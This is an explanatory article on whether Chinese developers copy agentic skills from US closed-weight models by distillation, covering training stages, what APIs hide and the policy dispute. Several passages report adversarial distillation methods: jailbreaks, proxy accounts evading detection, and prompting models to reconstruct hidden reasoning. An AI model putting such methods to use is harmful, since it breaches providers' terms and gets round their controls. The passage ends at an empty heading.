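# Can Chinese AI developers gain agentic capabilities by distilling US closed-weight models?

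## How AI agents are trained and what a rival can learn from their outputs

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. US officials and AI companies say that Chinese developers use it to copy American models' ability to carry out long tasks with tools. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. These American models are closed-weight, which means that the developer keeps their parameters (the numbers set during training) and outsiders see only their outputs. How much of the ability can a rival gain from those outputs alone?

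### What an agent does

A language model on its own only generates text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions it writes and feeds the results back to it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, runs the tools and keeps the record.

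*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness puts the user's request at the end of a long prompt, after a list of tools (a command shell, a planning tool, web search), a note on which folders the model may change, and the name of the current folder. The model first outputs some reasoning and a tool call, which is a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the file's text to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which can then output another tool call, such as one that edits the file. The loop continues until the model writes an ordinary message instead of a tool call, in this case that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture.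 When the user replies that something is missing from the diagram, the loop starts again with all of the earlier material still in the prompt.

The full record of such a job, including its messages, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory. An exchange is one request to the model and its reply. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes a task, so the reported figures on copying, which are given in exchanges, are not counts of tasks. The harness runs on the customer's side and keeps the history, so a customer who uses an agent normally ends up with most of the trajectory on disk, without breaking into anything.

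### Where the skill comes from

Developers train these models in stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text and code. This gives it most of its general knowledge, but after this stage it simply continues the text it is given and does not reliably do what a user asks.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects example outputs and trains the model to reproduce them, so that it learns to answer requests, write tool calls in the exact format the harness expects, and stop when the job is done. SFT uses much less data than pretraining, though not a trivial amount. The open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of SFT data, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, whose author worked on the model.

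The developer then uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts each task many times and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. An RL environment supplies the tools for the task and an automatic way to score the result. For coding, an environment might be a copy of a software project with a known bug, a shell to work in, and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. Researchers call the data from these attempts on-policy because the model being trained generated it.

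As far as outsiders can tell, agentic skill mostly forms in this RL stage, though closed developers publish too little for anyone to put a percentage on it. There is good reason to expect this, because long tasks depend on noticing and repairing errors. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time but cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. The errors a model has to repair are its own, and somebody else's demonstrations contain different errors or none. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this mismatch as exposure bias. The student trains on the teacher's sequences but must later continue its own flawed ones, and the problem compounds over long trajectories. RL avoids this by training the model on the situations its own actions lead to.

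The earlier stages still matter to RL because a model needs some competence before RL can do much for it. If every attempt at a task fails, there is no success to reinforce. A few good demonstrations from a stronger model could help a lot here, but they cannot replace the model's own attempts. Interconnects points out that generating those attempts takes up most of the computing in RL, and that they cannot come from another model.

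### Distillation in its original sense

Distillation began as a way to reduce the compute needed to run large models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) observes that a trained classifier gives a probability to every possible answer, and that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. A student model that sees only the label "BMW" does not receive this information.

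The classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so that the small ones become large enough to learn from. The student then trains to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_k q(k \mid x)\,\log p(k \mid x)$$

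where $x$ is the input, $q$ is the teacher's probability for answer $k$ and $p$ is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two agree on every answer, right and wrong.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained the usual way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the examples used for the transfer. After they corrected a single setting for that class, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had seen no 3s in training and had learned to recognise them from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

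A language model is also a classifier, one that picks the next token over and over. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wrote the loss for text by adding up the same expression over every position $j$:

$$L = -\sum_j \sum_k q(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j})\,\log p(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j})$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and $t_{<j}$ is the text so far. Suppose that in the README task the teacher gives a 70% probability to reading the file first, 25% to listing the folder, and 5% to everything else. (Real models assign probabilities to tokens, not whole actions, but the idea is the same.) A student trained with this formula gets the teacher's full set of probabilities at every position in a single trajectory.

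### What a closed API leaves

Outside developers use closed-weight models through an API, a paid service that replies to requests from their programs. The formula above requires the teacher's probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position. It also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so that their probabilities can be compared. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, notes that the strongest teachers usually meet neither requirement.

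So the rival has only the text. In the README example, it sees that the teacher read the file, but not that the teacher gave listing the folder a 25% probability. Van Duijn and colleagues show that the target then becomes 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for every other token, which reduces the inner sum to $-\log p$ of that one token and makes the training ordinary SFT on the teacher's writing. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a refinement, treats this as the standard way to distil a proprietary model such as GPT-5 or Claude. Interconnects prefers to call the modern practice "synthetic data", because the technical form of distillation is not possible through an API.

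Closed APIs that hide a model's output probabilities seem to make copying more expensive rather than impossible. A rival can still train a student model on text sampled from the teacher, the model being copied. Kim and Rush note that the student's average $-\log p$ on such text estimates the loss for matching the teacher's probabilities over whole texts. Training on samples therefore moves the student toward the same target with more noise, which a rival can reduce by buying more samples. In Kim and Rush's translation experiments, students trained on the teacher's translations did better from English to German than students trained to match its word probabilities, and about as well from Thai to English. The models were small, and the experimenters had the teacher's weights and could pick out its highest-scoring translations, so the results don't carry over directly to agents.

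Hiding the reasoning hurts a rival more, because the rival cannot recover it by collecting more final answers. Current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they reply or call a tool, and the customer usually does not receive it.

| Part of the teacher | What an API customer usually gets |
|---|---|
| Replies | Full text |
| Tool calls | Full text, including the exact commands |
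| Results of tools the customer runs | Everything, since they come from the customer's own machine |
| Reasoning trace | A summary or nothing, often with an encrypted copy |
| Token probabilities | Nothing for many reasoning models; at most the top few candidates for some others |
| Weights | Nothing |
| The environments and scoring used in its RL | Nothing |

OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, states that customers pay for reasoning tokens but cannot see them through the API. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells developers that they never see the raw reasoning. They receive a summary or an empty field, plus an encrypted copy of the reasoning that their program sends back unchanged so that the model can continue its reasoning. Bolin's README example also contains a short, readable summary and a block of encrypted text.

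Some models' full reasoning has been available. Anthropic's *使用擴展思考進行構建*, a Chinese-language edition of its guide to extended thinking, says that the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, and that customers with a rare need for the full reasoning of Claude 4 models could ask the sales team. The guide also says that a different model writes the reasoning summaries, so a rival that trains on them is partly imitating the summariser. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss exposes its raw reasoning to whoever runs it, unlike the company's hosted models, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. In mid-2025, Microsoft listed token probabilities among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support on its Azure cloud.

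The missing reasoning matters more for some tasks than others. A rival can easily guess why an agent reads a file before editing it. But the visible record of a two-hour debugging session may show thirty commands and a one-line fix, while the explanations for the bug that the model considered and rejected stay on the developer's servers.

### Four ways to use a teacher

The most obvious use of API access is to train on a teacher model's answers, but a rival can also use it in three other ways, which support different stages of training.

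Most obviously, a developer can use the teacher's outputs as demonstrations for a student model to imitate. The developer gives the teacher thousands of tasks like the README one, keeps the trajectories that succeeded, and runs SFT on them. In a small example from Van Duijn and colleagues, a user asks about the weekend weather in Leiden and whether to bring an umbrella. The teacher calls a forecast tool, which returns rain for Saturday and clear skies for Sunday, and recommends the umbrella for Saturday. A program then checks that the call was well formed and that the answer fits the forecast, and only trajectories that pass both checks go into the training set. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* stresses a drawback of training on text, which is that it mixes the teacher's decisions with its phrasing and tone, so part of a small student's training goes toward learning the style. Researchers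 disagree about how capable an agent this kind of imitation can produce.

Because the real reasoning is hidden, a rival may also ask for reconstructed reasoning. For example, it can give a model a maths problem with a finished solution and ask for steps that could have led there. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made requests of this kind to Claude. The reconstructed steps may not match the ones the model actually took, but they may not need to match to be useful for training. *TraceForge* (2026) cites earlier work in which student models trained on invented traces, built from questions, answers and sometimes summaries, outperformed those trained on answers alone and, in some settings, those trained on the original traces. The same work had weaker results on coding, so this method may be less useful for copying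 a coding agent.

The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. For example, the student writes four fixes for the same bug, and the teacher scores each on whether it fixes the bug, whether it breaks anything else, and whether the code is readable. RL then trains the student to produce fixes like those that scored higher. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman describe a similar method in which the teacher ranks pairs of responses or rates the quality of data the rival already has. The Frontier Model Forum, the US developers' industry body, adds in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* that a rival can ask the grader to explain its whole method and train on the explanation.

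Grading avoids exposure bias because the student learns from its own attempts. But while a company that holds the teacher's weights can score every token the student writes, an API customer gets a grade for the whole attempt. Using the teacher live during an RL run also requires access that lasts the whole run. Interconnects called this extremely unlikely in DeepSeek's case because the requests were scattered over so many accounts. A rival could instead collect grades in advance and train its own grader on them. Where tests can score the work automatically, as with many bug fixes, it hardly needs a teacher for grading.

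Reinforcement learning (RL) does need a large number of new practice tasks. A developer can repeatedly ask the teacher for a small program with a planted bug and a test that fails until the bug is fixed. The student practises on these tasks and the tests score its attempts, so it may never see a solution written by the teacher. Anthropic says that generating tens of thousands of unique RL tasks was one of the two main aims of the copying it detected. The other was collecting good responses to train on directly.

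A developer can run all of its reinforcement learning (RL) on its own chips, with its own engineers, and still have taken the tasks or the scoring from an American model. Showing that a Chinese developer did its own RL therefore doesn't rule out distillation, which makes the argument over Chinese models harder to settle.

### Whose model, and on what terms

Distillation is common. Anthropic says that leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, and Wildeford and Bearman note that Google Cloud and OpenAI offer customers official ways to do it. A distilled model can even outperform the model it learned from. According to Interconnects, the mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus for a time, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from internal versions of Opus. This is limited evidence of what a rival could achieve, because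 Anthropic has its own models' weights, output probabilities and raw reasoning, and a rival has none of them.

The US security agencies that accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 described distillation itself as a legitimate technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies objected to coordinated extraction, misused accounts and efforts to get around the providers' controls. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction. It treats distillation within a company, or from an open model whose licence permits it, as authorised. What it calls adversarial distillation often involves hidden or indirect access and a breach of the teacher model's terms of use.

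The dispute is about using a competitor's models in violation of its terms. Most commercial APIs forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, as van Duijn and colleagues note, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The ban on training competitors predates the dispute with China, and providers have enforced it unevenly. According to Interconnects, American academics and builders of open models worried about it a lot in 2022 and 2023, but the worry died down later in 2024, and no provider has taken action against any of the smaller developers.

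## The view that copying US models replaces independent research

The White House is interested in Chinese developers' breaches of US companies' terms of use because some US officials and policy analysts believe that copying American models lets these developers skip much of the research behind them. If this is true, China can stay close behind the United States with far less money and far fewer advanced chips.

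### The argument in five steps

People who hold this view rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but their articles and official documents add up to something like this:

1. Finding out how to make a good agent is expensive. A developer has to discover which tasks to train on, how to score them and which methods keep working on larger models, and many of its experiments fail. Wildeford and Bearman put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent on computing for research and development (R&D) since 2024 at $18 billion.
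2. The finished agent displays the result in every reply. Wildeford and Bearman compare the copier to a restaurant owner who orders a famous rival's best dish hundreds of times to work out the recipe.
3. Replies are cheap, and a developer can reuse them. A former engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told Reuters that the attraction is making one expensive query do repeated work, according to the article on AsiaOne. In one university project, researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model.
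4. So a follower can buy the result without paying for the search, and can do it again whenever a better model comes out. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.
5. Restrictions on chip exports then protect the American lead less than they seem to. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. That advantage is worth less if a Chinese company can buy the results of American computing one reply at a time.

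Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in the council's July 2026 interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that American companies won't be able to justify spending billions of dollars on new models if Chinese companies can copy them for free.

Supporters of the argument disagree about what it means for chip controls. The Just Security article treats distillation as a way to undercut the controls "at the software layer". Anthropic thinks copying makes the controls more important, because a company needs advanced chips to extract capabilities at scale. McGuire wants to cut Chinese developers off from American computing power so that they struggle with the parts of training they cannot copy. Both Anthropic and McGuire assume that copying leaves a lot of expensive work to do. If replies bought from US models could replace that work, taking away the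 chips would achieve little.

### What officials and companies claim

The White House made its accusation in NSTM-4, a memo dated 23 April 2026 from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to the heads of federal agencies. Kratsios alleged that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he described jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and proxy accounts that evade detection. He said these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that they can also strip out safeguards.

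Kratsios was more cautious about how well the copying works, writing in a passage quoted by Asia Times that models from these campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He also warned companies that build on "such fragile foundations" not to trust those models as American defences improve. His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that copying replaces research. A company that has trained a skill into its own model keeps the skill after losing access to the US model, but then needs another way to improve it.

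By September the official position was much stronger. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and said it significantly shortens development times and lowers training costs. They based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Millions of exchanges are evidence that the companies badly wanted the outputs, but not of how much the outputs improved their models. The agencies may know more than they can publish.

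In November, a US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, AsiaOne reports. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disputed this and called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and Reuters gives no measurements from either side. The official's claim is also only about the narrowing of the gap, and distillation could explain most of a recent gain even if the Chinese companies had built most of the underlying model themselves.

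Anthropic made a weaker claim in February, writing that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It can see the requests that reach Claude but not its rivals' training runs, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that distillation yields a significant percentage of the training process at effectively no cost, but "not the whole thing".

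Others who want the government to act say they are unsure how large the effect is. Wildeford and Bearman call it "unclear and disputed", partly because another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training and don't always improve the result. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the think tank SCSP (the Special Competitive Studies Project), grants that Chinese engineering gains are real and that benchmark scores alone cannot separate them from gains due to distillation. So most people who worry about copying don't go as far as claiming that it *replaces* research. The three agencies come closest to that claim.

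### What a follower can save

The economic part of the argument depends on how AI companies spend their research money. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) separated the final training runs that produce released models from all other R&D computing, which goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. They combined an earlier estimate for OpenAI with figures that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

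| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |

A follower that already knew what to build could in principle have avoided most of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent, because it would not have needed to repeat failed experiments or train three versions of a model to find out which works.

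Buying outputs costs very little by comparison. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of text from Claude, which would cost $2.5 million at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. The real bill may well have been higher, since an agent's harness sends the whole history back with each request. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 1,600 times the $2.5 million estimate. Much of that money paid for things other than the skills MiniMax wanted, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap helps explain why the argument persuades people.

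American spending has risen quickly since 2024, so copying could save more. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D computing in 2025. The actual figure may have been higher, because TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of the company's R&D spending that year went to Microsoft, one of its main computing suppliers. For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If R&D still takes about half of OpenAI's computing, as it did in 2025, it would cost around $25 billion this year. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of running its models for customers.

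If copying US models replaces independent research, final training runs should take up a larger share of the copying companies' R&D compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai mostly doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without them, its share falls to about 12%, which Denain and Wu regard as a lower bound. They call the evidence inconclusive, since it covers only three companies and has wide error bars for each.

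The spending figures stop in September 2025, but the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory places MiniMax's distillation in late 2025. This makes the figures weaker still as evidence about distillation, although Denain and Wu note that MiniMax's high share is consistent with the large copying campaign that Anthropic reported. The figures do show that both Chinese companies were still experimenting up to that September, with more than three quarters of their R&D computing going to something other than final runs.

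A follower also saves money in ways that don't depend on a rival's outputs. It can read papers, hire people, hear rumours, or just learn that something is possible and concentrate on that. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. Blocking every proxy account would not remove these savings, and some of what looks like the benefit of distillation probably comes from going second.

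### Why agents look like a good target

The argument is supposed to apply especially well to agentic skill, partly because the skill is new. The public web is full of finished code but has far fewer complete records of somebody using a shell for two hours to find a bug, including the commands that led nowhere. A developer that wants thousands of such records has to produce them or get them from a model that can already do the work.

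Agents also account for much of the money in AI. Customers pay for models that write, debug and deploy software with little supervision, and American developers compete to provide them. Anthropic describes agentic reasoning, tool use and coding as Claude's most differentiated capabilities and says the distillation campaigns it detected targeted them. Wildeford and Bearman add that a good coding agent helps its owner build the next model by generating training data, writing infrastructure and running evaluations. A company that copies such an agent therefore gets a better research tool as well as a better product, and the benefit could compound.

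An agent's trajectory shows a customer how the agent worked as well as what it produced, while a chatbot's essay shows only the result. Whether this makes agentic skills easier to copy than other skills depends on how much the reasoning missing from the trajectory matters, and on how well a student model can learn to fix its own mistakes from a record of the teacher model's mistakes.

### What would have to be true

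McGuire's version of the claim is fairly easy to satisfy because it requires only that model outputs save a follower some of the work. Copying can *replace* research only if several harder conditions are all met.

Copying US models can replace independent research only if a model trained on an agent's trajectories learns to plan, notice its own errors and recover from them on unfamiliar tasks. If it learns only the format of tool calls and some common actions, its developer still has to do the reinforcement learning research that copying was supposed to replace.

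The work that copying doesn't replace must also be feasible for a company with limited chips. Epoch AI studied smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its own R1 model. These models needed orders of magnitude less pretraining compute to reach a given score on a test of competition mathematics, but only several times less on graduate-level science questions. Across a broad range of skills, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D computing in the first half of 2025, about an eleventh of Anthropic's rate that year. By these figures, distillation would close much of the computing gap, but not all of it. A developer that cared only about coding agents might close more of it.

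The strong version of this view also requires that Chinese developers would be well behind where they are now if they had done everything else the same but never trained on an American model's outputs. Showing that they copied and improved isn't enough, because they publish original methods, read everyone else's and employ strong engineers, which could also explain the improvement. Nobody outside these companies can compare their progress with and without the copying.

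Finally, copying can replace research only if American developers keep selling access to their best models and followers can keep obtaining it. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies could reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. A developer that had given up its own research would then have nothing new to copy. It also couldn't expect to take the lead by copying, because that would require methods the leading companies don't already have.

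## The view that copying helps but does not replace independent research

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped build the open model Olmo 3, accepts that Chinese developers train on Claude's outputs, but doubts that this explains much of how good their models are. Outputs are easy to collect, but using them to improve a model takes a lot of work, and much of that work is the research that copying is supposed to replace.

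### How much the outputs help

Lambert made his first estimate in February 2026, after Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of distilling its models. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens of text, roughly 7 to 20 times the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, but he thinks the MiniMax and Moonshot data could meaningfully improve a model. Even so, he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the results of the Chinese developers' training.

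Lambert describes the benefit of distillation as "jagged". It is largest when a developer enters a field where it has no training data or methods of its own. His *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* uses the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US models are far ahead. A developer that is behind could write some physics problems, collect a leading model's answers and use them for a first round of supervised fine-tuning. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand put the gain from this kind of head start at "a few months on a specific domain".

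Agentic skill was one of these fields when the copying happened. Lambert wrote in February that Claude had become much more valuable for teaching agentic behaviour than earlier versions, because no other model quite matched it. He expected this advantage to fade within months as other models caught up. His general doubts about distillation therefore apply less to agents in early 2026 than to, say, mathematics, where developers already had many good teacher models.

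Lambert also has a different explanation for why Chinese developers buy so much text. Export controls limit the supply of chips, so some developers have more money than they can spend on them, and an API lets them pay to use somebody else's. Much of what they buy is fairly routine work, such as cleaning and rewriting data they already have. If he is right, part of the copying makes up for a shortage of computing power and replaces very little research.

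### Why a strong teacher may not be enough

In experiments with open models, stronger models have not consistently been better teachers. Lambert says that OpenThoughts and Olmo, the leading projects that publish their supervised fine-tuning data for reasoning models, have had great difficulty improving that data by switching to stronger teachers. According to Lambert and Brand, one of the best open datasets still relies on answers from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small Alibaba model. Nobody knows why newer teachers don't do better. Lambert says he doesn't know whether training on Claude's reasoning would make Olmo smarter, even if he had full access to it.

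This is a problem for the restaurant comparison, in which a copier who orders a better dish gets a better recipe. But the evidence comes from open research teams, and a company with more staff and a bigger model may have found a way around the difficulty. Lambert suspects that the Chinese developers have, and says he would love them to explain how. If so, their own research is hard to separate from their copying, because some of the research is about how to copy well.

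Lambert calls SFT the start of a long process that includes generating more data, filtering it and running reinforcement learning at scale. He and Brand say a million agent trajectories from Claude or GPT would have brought a developer much closer to the best models a few years ago than they would now, because SFT accounted for more of a model's final performance then.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued instead that distillation matters more as RL grows, because a developer that is behind can use a leading American model to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert and Brand reply that this would be far too expensive and slow. They recall that the American company Thinking Machines used roughly 20 to 40 million attempts in one final RL run.

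Cost may be less of an obstacle than Lambert and Brand suggest. Suppose each attempt is 50,000 tokens long and the grader costs $10 per million input tokens. Grading 20 million attempts would then cost $10 million, a large but not absurd sum for MiniMax, which spent $141 million on R&D computing over a year. The volume of traffic is better evidence for their view. Twenty million gradings would exceed the roughly 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot combined, for all purposes.

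Their reply doesn't address using a teacher model to write the practice tasks. Lambert himself says that getting good prompts is now often the hardest part, especially prompts that come with environments for later RL. Anthropic says the copiers wanted tens of thousands of tasks. Writing that many would take very few requests compared with 20 million gradings, and the tasks would help with the stage of training that Lambert considers most important.

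A stronger argument from Lambert and Brand is that if Chinese models were good only because of distillation, everyone else could catch up by distilling the Chinese models. Anyone can run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and collect as many outputs as they like, including its reasoning, without fake accounts. Yet Lambert and Brand don't expect anyone to match it through supervised fine-tuning alone. This suggests that outputs aren't enough to produce a leading model, though it doesn't show how much they help a company that also has good engineers and a lot of chips.

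### Slower, not stopped

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute who previously advised the US State Department on China, writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that ending distillation attacks would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". He grants that distillation helps Chinese developers get reasoning started in their models. But he credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and describes Moonshot's work on agent swarms, in which many agents share a task, as homegrown.

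He still supports sanctions against companies that commit fraud by setting up networks of fake accounts and building systems to avoid detection. He considers it fair competition to train on the open internet or distil deliberately open models. Because the evidence so far comes from the American companies making the accusations, he wants an independent body to be able to verify it before the government punishes anyone. LawAI, a legal research organisation, supports part of this distinction in its commentary. It concludes that false identities could support a claim under US computer fraud law, but that distillation itself is very unlikely to support a trade secret claim, which Fedasiuk thinks fits best.

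Fedasiuk's essay is not entirely consistent about how much copying matters. He says distillation explains less of Chinese performance than many people in Washington believe, but also that Chinese developers are converting billions of dollars of American research spending into free models. Both can be true only if distillation's contribution is still large, and he doesn't estimate it. He also doesn't say how much slower China would be without copying, so "slow, not stop" could mean a delay of three months or three years.

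CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* similarly argues that China will reach advanced AI within a few years, whatever mix of distillation and engineering went into its current models.

Despite their doubts about the size of the transfer, Wildeford and Bearman want strong countermeasures, including export restrictions and sanctions on the companies involved. They reason that copying costs the Chinese companies almost nothing, so even a modest benefit will encourage more of it unless countermeasures make it more expensive. They also warn against overestimating China. During the Cold War, American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in missile production, and Wildeford and Bearman think distillation could similarly make Chinese AI look more independently developed than it is.

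Lambert has similar doubts about the facts but draws nearly the opposite policy lesson. In *The distillation panic*, published on Interconnects in May, he argues that people should call the misconduct "jailbreaking" or "abuse", because the phrase "distillation attack" gives a bad name to a technique that academics and small companies depend on. He wants to stop developers from extracting hidden reasoning, but he worries that vague rules against distillation would in effect drive Chinese open-weight models out of the United States, when American researchers have no immediate substitute.

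### Replies from China

Chinese officials mostly defend distillation. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials complained that developers were collecting output from American models. AsiaOne, citing a US official, reports that the Chinese side called distillation a standard development method and said it was open to acting where the practice amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that China also insisted in July that its AI sector had progressed independently.

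After the US security agencies issued their advisory in September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique and a common practice "for mutual learning among AI models". The ministry's reported remarks don't address the agencies' complaint, which was about misused accounts and evaded controls.

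Moonshot has been more specific about Kimi K3, the open-weight model it launched in July. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, a Chinese news report, quotes Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, as denying that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model. He credited its performance to original changes in architecture, which Moonshot says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that a Moonshot employee also mocked the US accusations by pointing to the release dates.

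Huang Zhenxin's denial does not rule out distillation. A model with an original architecture can still learn from trajectories that Claude produced, because the architecture determines how efficiently the model learns from its training data, not what the data teaches it.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised Moonshot's decision to release K3's weights but conceded that K3 was an excellent model that could not be explained by distillation alone, according to IT之家's *OpenAI战略未来主管批Kimi K3开源* (2026). His concession carries more weight because he works for an American competitor and had reason to say otherwise.

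Chinese academics make a similar case and are more open about the drawbacks of copying. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a shortcut that cannot replace deeper innovation. Its main examples are architectural, such as DeepSeek's methods for reducing the computation needed to process long texts. An API customer could not have copied these advances from a model's replies, but they mostly make models cheaper to train and run, and they don't explain where agentic skill came from. The article also predicts that an American crackdown would raise costs in the late stages of training and leave a shortage of high-quality synthetic data, but would speed up original Chinese work in the longer run.

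Some Chinese researchers were warning about dependence on distillation two years ago. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked in Shanghai, trained an Alibaba model on tens of thousands of solutions from OpenAI's o1 models. On a 30-problem American mathematics contest, it solved 13 problems, one more than o1-preview, while o1-mini solved 21. Despite this result, they argued that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher, and that researchers who rely on distillation stop developing new methods and never learn how to. The first claim is too strong for a model that is later trained with its own RL, and Lambert rejects it, but the worry about skills doesn't depend on it.

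Kevin Xu of the investment firm Interconnected Capital, whom Lambert quotes in *The distillation panic*, suggests that copying may be good for the leading American companies, because developers who are "addicted to distillation" never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Cutting them off would give the United States a short-term advantage but might force China to become a stronger competitor. His argument holds only if Chinese developers are neglecting their own research, which Lambert and Fedasiuk both deny.

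### Borrowing in both directions

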